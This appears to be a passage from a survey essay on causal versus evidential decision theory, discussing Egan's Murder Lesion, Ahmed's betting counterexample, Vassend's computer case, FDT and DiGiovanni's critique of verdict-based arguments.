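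Cantwell's *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory* (2010) treats decision theory as a theory of rational decisions instead of rational acts. A decision can change what an agent believes before it acts, and Cantwell argues that some agents can bring themselves to perform the best act only if they update by imaging. Conditioning discards the possibilities that conflict with what the agent supposes and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Imaging moves the probability of each discarded possibility to the most similar one that remains. If a non-shooter supposes that it shoots, the most similar possibility is presumably one in which it has the same brain, so the probability of the lesion stays at 0.2 and the agent can bring itself to shoot. Imaging helps only an agent that already believes shooting is the best act.

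### Ahmed's reply

In *Smokers and psychos*, Ahmed (2010) argues that Egan's cases add nothing to any existing argument against CDT, because if CDT is right about Newcomb's problem, it is also right about Egan's cases.

A two-boxer admits that taking both boxes is evidence that the opaque box is empty, but takes both anyway because the choice can't empty the box. Someone who accepts this reasoning should apparently apply it to the person with the gun too. Shooting is evidence of the lesion but can't cause it, so the probability of the lesion should stay at 0.2.

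However, the parallel is incomplete. Someone who has become certain of taking both boxes still thinks that doing so is better by $1,000, while someone who has become certain of shooting thinks that shooting is worse by 16.7. One can therefore consistently take both boxes and refuse to shoot by holding that CDT should use an agent's beliefs at the end of deliberation. Ahmed's claim holds if CDT uses the agent's initial beliefs. Either way, the smoker is in the same position as the two-boxer, so Egan's cases do little to weaken the argument for smoking.

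These cases do cause trouble for repairs to EDT modelled on the smoking case. *Egan and Agents* proposes that an agent should replace EDT's conditional probabilities, where they would mislead it, with fictive ones that are equal for every act. In the smoking-gene problem, any equal values work, because smoking then has an expected utility 10 higher than not smoking. In the Murder Lesion, the agent should shoot if the common value is below 0.25 and not shoot if it is above, so the agent also needs to know which value to use.

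Pruss (2010), in *Causal decision theory and determinism*, argues that an agent should try to choose A over B if and only if A together with K is better than B together with K, where K is the true account of how outcomes depend on what the agent does. The agent should go by its best estimate of the difference in value. For Pruss, medical cases like the smoking gene show that EDT's way of making this estimate sometimes fails, and Egan's cases show the same of CDT's way, but neither undermines the aim. In the smoking-gene problem, the difference is 10 under every hypothesis about the gene, so the agent doesn't need an estimate. In the Murder Lesion, it is either 10 or −30, so the choice depends on the estimate.

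### Where the lesion acts

Soares and Levinstein treat the Murder Lesion as an alleged counterexample to FDT, and argue that FDT reaches the right verdict once the case is spelled out correctly. Demski cites their discussion when he calls lesion problems ill-posed.

As with the gene, the story doesn't settle what the lesion acts on. You have no qualms and know your aim, so it presumably doesn't work by changing what you want. The remark that people with the lesion can "bring themselves to shoot" suggests that it acts on nerve, and that many people without it decide to shoot but can't pull the trigger. In that case the thing you decide is whether to try. The following calculation uses Joyce's figures but is not in the paper. If everyone tries:

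EU(try) = 0.2 × 0.8 × (−30) + 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = −4.8 + 0.8 = −4

EU(don't try) = 0

If some people never try, the rates among those who do must be higher, and trying scores even worse. As long as people with and without the lesion are equally likely to try, trying is not evidence of the lesion, so EDT and CDT give it the same score. Both recommend not trying, which is the answer Egan wanted. The Murder Lesion is therefore not a counterexample to CDT when spelled out this way. If the lesion instead biases the decision, the consistency objection applies again, because people who reason flawlessly from the same information would all make the same decision.

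Egan's Psychopath Button raises a similar question. You can press a button that kills all psychopaths. You would like a world without them, but you would much rather live with them than die, and you are confident that only a psychopath would press it. Soares and Levinstein think that CDT gets this case nearly right if the agent deliberates until its opinions settle, since it ends up almost sure that it won't press. In the reading they prefer for FDT, a psychopath is someone who would act in certain ways in certain circumstances. The output of your decision procedure then helps to determine whether you are one, so FDT recommends not pressing the button. They also mention a reading in which psychopathy is a separate condition that partly controls what people do, as the lesion does. A gene is more like a separate condition, since carrying it is not the same thing as being disposed to smoke.

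Ahmed replied to Egan without defending CDT, and he gives his own counterexample to it in *Causal Decision Theory is false*. In this example, Billy has written a proposition P on a slip of paper and offers Suzie two bets.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Suzie is $9 better off with Bet 1 than with Bet 2 whether P is true or false, so CDT recommends Bet 1. But P is a claim about the causes of her choice that is false if she takes Bet 1 and true if she takes Bet 2. She is therefore certain to lose $1 if she takes Bet 1 and to win $1 if she takes Bet 2. Ahmed concludes that CDT's advice is plainly wrong.

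This example challenges the case for smoking more than Egan's examples do. If all carriers of the gene smoke and nobody else does, every smoker does badly and every abstainer does well, even though smoking is better by 10 in either state, just as Bet 1 is better by $9. Anyone who would take Bet 2 but still smoke in this version needs to explain why. The argument doesn't apply to the running example, where the correlation is weaker and choosing to smoke or abstain doesn't guarantee how well someone does.

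### Leaving a computer alone

A different kind of argument for CDT avoids correlated acts and outcomes. *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend 2022) starts from a computer that usually works but occasionally freezes. You know nothing about computers and have no repair shop nearby. You should obviously leave it alone, and Vassend gives two reasons: leaving it alone won't change how likely it is to work, and trying to repair it will make it less likely to work. He argues that EDT can't accept both reasons at once.

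Vassend's simplest model has three variables, each with two possible values. U is a hidden state of the machine, X is a part that adjusts itself to U, and the machine works exactly when X and U match. He gives no exact probabilities, but suppose that each value of U has probability 0.5 and that X matches U 90 per cent of the time.

1. Left alone, the machine works with probability 0.9.
2. If you force X to take its first value, X no longer responds to U. The machine then works only if U happens to have its first value, which has probability 0.5.
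3. If you force X to take its second value, the probability is again 0.5.
4. You could also go to the cinema, which leaves the machine as it was, at 0.9.

CDT represents each repair as an intervention that cuts the arrow from U to X, and the cinema as no intervention. The reasons for doing nothing are then all true at once.

For EDT, Vassend takes "going to the cinema makes no difference" to mean that the probability of the machine working, given that you go, equals its unconditional probability. But the unconditional probability is an average of the probabilities given each act, weighted by how likely each act is. If you are 80 per cent likely to go to the cinema and 10 per cent likely to try each repair, the unconditional probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, so conditioning on going to the cinema raises it to 0.9. More generally, a weighted average can't equal the largest value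 in it if any smaller value has positive weight.

The more sophisticated forms of EDT don't avoid this result. Vassend interprets both the tickle defence and ratifiability as ways of holding fixed a confounder, a variable that produces a misleading correlation between act and outcome. In the smoking-gene problem, the confounder is the gene or the desire. In the computer case, nothing connects your choice with the machine's hidden state, so there is no confounder to hold fixed.

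Vassend wants the proof to work even for agents that assign no probabilities to their own acts, so he requires only that some assignment would fit their other beliefs. This condition is too weak, because if going to the cinema leaves the probabilities unchanged, an assignment that gives it probability 1 always fits, and then both reasons can be true. The proof also works only if the agent gives a repair some positive probability. That is reasonable for someone who is still deciding, but it brings back the assumption that Vassend hoped to avoid.

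A follower of EDT could also accept the result. The increase from 0.82 to 0.9 comes from learning that you haven't tampered with the computer, not from any effect of the film on it, and EDT still ranks the cinema first. Vassend replies that your unconditional probability should come from how the computer has behaved so far, not from a guess about whether you will interfere with it.

Vassend's best point concerns how an agent could know the conditional probabilities. You have only watched the computer run untouched. To predict what happens when someone forces X to a value, you need to know that X normally responds to U and that forcing it breaks the connection, and that is causal knowledge. A defender of EDT can put the forced values into a single probability distribution and condition on the act, but Vassend answers that causal reasoning produced the distribution. If EDT may use any distribution,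 its defender can also set the probability of cancer at 0.26 for smokers and non-smokers alike. EDT would then give the same scores as CDT in the running example, without any tickle, and the two theories would no longer differ.

That is a serious objection to followers of EDT who hope to do without causation. It matters less to those who, like Price, think that beliefs about causes should shape conditional probabilities. They can agree that predicting an act's results requires causal knowledge and still deny that only the act's effects should count in choosing it.

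### Why ain'cha rich?

Comparing how their followers fare seems a neutral way to test the two theories. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers make this comparison when they ask two-boxers, "why ain'cha rich?" If a decision theory is meant to help people get what they want, the wealth of one-boxers looks like strong evidence against causal decision theory. Causal decision theorists answer that two-boxers never had the chance of a million dollars, because each of them faced an empty box and $1,000, and took the $1,000.

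Whatever one thinks of that answer, groups that take one box in Newcomb's problem clearly end up richer, but in the smoking-gene problem, which group does better depends on how people came to follow their theories. The table gives average utilities in the running example if everyone enjoys smoking.

| How people come to follow their theories | CDT followers | EDT followers |
|---|---|---|
| The gene has no influence, and EDT followers abstain | −16 | −26 |
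| The gene has no influence, and EDT followers smoke, as the tickle defence allows | −16 | −16 |
| The gene inclines people to CDT, so the 320 smokers follow CDT and the 680 abstainers follow EDT | −40 | −14.7 |

CDT wins in the first row, neither theory wins in the second, and EDT wins in the third. But the third row compares a group in which half the people carry the gene with one in which hardly anyone does. In Demski's robot case, CDT's followers do better even though all the probabilities are accurate.

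Practice rounds show the same difference. If you played Newcomb's problem hundreds of times with play money, the opaque box would be full whenever you took it alone and empty whenever you took both. By the time the real money appeared, most people would want to take one box. Suppose you could also live many practice lives in the smoking-gene problem. If the statistics in the first table still applied to you, you would carry the gene in about 6 per cent of those lives if you always abstained and 50 per cent if you always smoked, compared with 20 per cent of the population. Your choices might somehow control how often you are born with the gene, in which case abstaining no longer looks foolish. If they don't, the correlation disappears once you choose freely, and smoking is safe.

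Evidential reasoning does better in some other problems, and causal reasoning does better in others. Soares and Levinstein retell a case of Ahmed's called Random Coin, in which the traveller fleeing Death can pay $1 to choose a city by tossing a coin that Death can't predict. If survival is worth $1,000, CDT always gives at least one city an expected value of $500 or more, and gives the coin $499. Agents who follow CDT therefore refuse the coin and die, while those who buy it survive half the time.

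A betting case from Frank Arntzenius has the opposite result. The Yankees beat the Red Sox nine times in ten. A bet on the Yankees wins 1 or loses 2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins 2 or loses 1. Before you choose, an oracle tells you whether you will win your bet. Either way, the Red Sox bet has the better payoff, so someone who follows EDT bets on the Red Sox every time and loses 0.7 per game on average, while someone who always bets on the Yankees gains 0.7.

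### Can a verdict count against a theory?

If results don't decide between the theories, people usually go back to their judgements about cases, and almost everyone judges that one should smoke. In *How to not do decision theory backwards*, DiGiovanni (2026) argues that such a judgement is not in itself a reason to reject a theory.

DiGiovanni opens with the example of a friend who plays a dice game at a casino. The rules were too complicated for the friend to work out the odds, but playing seemed intuitively right, so the friend concluded that the winning outcomes must be more probable. This is backwards, because the odds should support the decision to play. DiGiovanni thinks that decision theorists make a similar mistake when they adopt a theory because it delivers the verdicts they already wanted. Saying that one should smoke means that there are decisive reasons for smoking, so those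 reasons have to justify the verdict.

DiGiovanni shares the intuition about smoking and explains it by saying that choosing isn't about "managing the news", which means acting so as to receive evidence of good outcomes. But he also feels strongly that one should cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma with an exact copy of oneself, because the copy is logically guaranteed to do the same. Cooperating for that reason sounds very much like managing the news. Someone with both intuitions has to decide whether the guarantee is different from other evidence and, if it isn't, which of the two reasons to give up.

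FDT removes the conflict by identifying the agent with an algorithm that the copy also runs. DiGiovanni asks why anyone should believe that they are an algorithm. He names Soares and Levinstein among those who defend FDT mainly by showing that it gives the right verdicts in particular cases. In his view, the verdicts should instead follow from an account of what a decision-maker is. If he is right, FDT gains little support from recommending both smoking and taking one box.

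Testing theories by cases is nevertheless common practice. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, holds that Newcomb cases support CDT while Ahmed's examples support EDT, and looks for a new account that gets them all right. The practice has a good defence, because a judgement about a simple case may be more secure than any general principle. "Choose the act that would be the best news" sounds reasonable until someone describes a person following it and giving up a harmless pleasure to avoid a gene they either have or don't have. Such a judgement may also respond to a reason that nobody has yet put into words. Nozick called it wild to choose a career in order to have had a healthier father, and nine years later Gibbard and Harper explained why by distinguishing news from efficacy.

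DiGiovanni can accept much of this, since he allows that verdicts help people discover reasons and may even predict reasons still to be found. He doubts intuitions that people still can't give reasons for after long thought. People rarely find out whether such intuitions were right, so they have little reason to trust them. He would change his mind if someone showed that such intuitions had a good track record.

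This doubt has force against the stranger cases, such as the coin-flip creation problem, where readers disagree about the verdict as well as the reasons. It has less force against the original smoking-gene problem, where the reason is easy to state. Looking at reasons directly doesn't end the dispute either. DiGiovanni's example of a reason that needs no further support is that one should prefer A to B if A would certainly cause better consequences. A follower of EDT will not accept that as a starting point, because it recommends defecting against one's copy, which causes a better result whatever the copy does. It is hard to see how to challenge the principle without describing a case like that one.

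DiGiovanni cites Carlsmith's essay *Can you control the past?* for an argument that doesn't begin from verdicts. Carlsmith argues that managing the news looks less objectionable to someone who rejects libertarian free will, the view that free choices are not determined by what came before. If physics fixes both the past and the future, thinking that you make a difference to the past is no stranger than thinking that you make a difference to the future. Whether the agent will smoke is then as settled as whether it has the gene. CDT treats the act as open and the gene as fixed, and its defenders need to explain why it treats them differently.

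Causal decision theorists can reply that the future depends on deliberation but the past doesn't. If the agent had decided otherwise, the cigarette would be unsmoked and the gene would still be there. But that reply requires imagining a different choice with the same past. As Pruss points out, if determinism holds and there are no miracles, the true account of how outcomes depend on the agent's choice is incompatible with one of the two acts. The argument therefore makes EDT more attractive than one would expect from the charge that it recommends managing the news.

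These cases don't show that EDT is always right, and XOR Blackmail remains awkward even for people who accept EDT. EDT recommends paying once the demand arrives, but a policy of paying changes only when demands arrive, not whether the disaster strikes. If the blackmailer instead caused the disaster whenever it expected a refusal, a policy of paying would prevent the disaster. The original smoking-gene problem resembles the first version of the blackmail case, because a policy of abstaining doesn't change who carries the gene.
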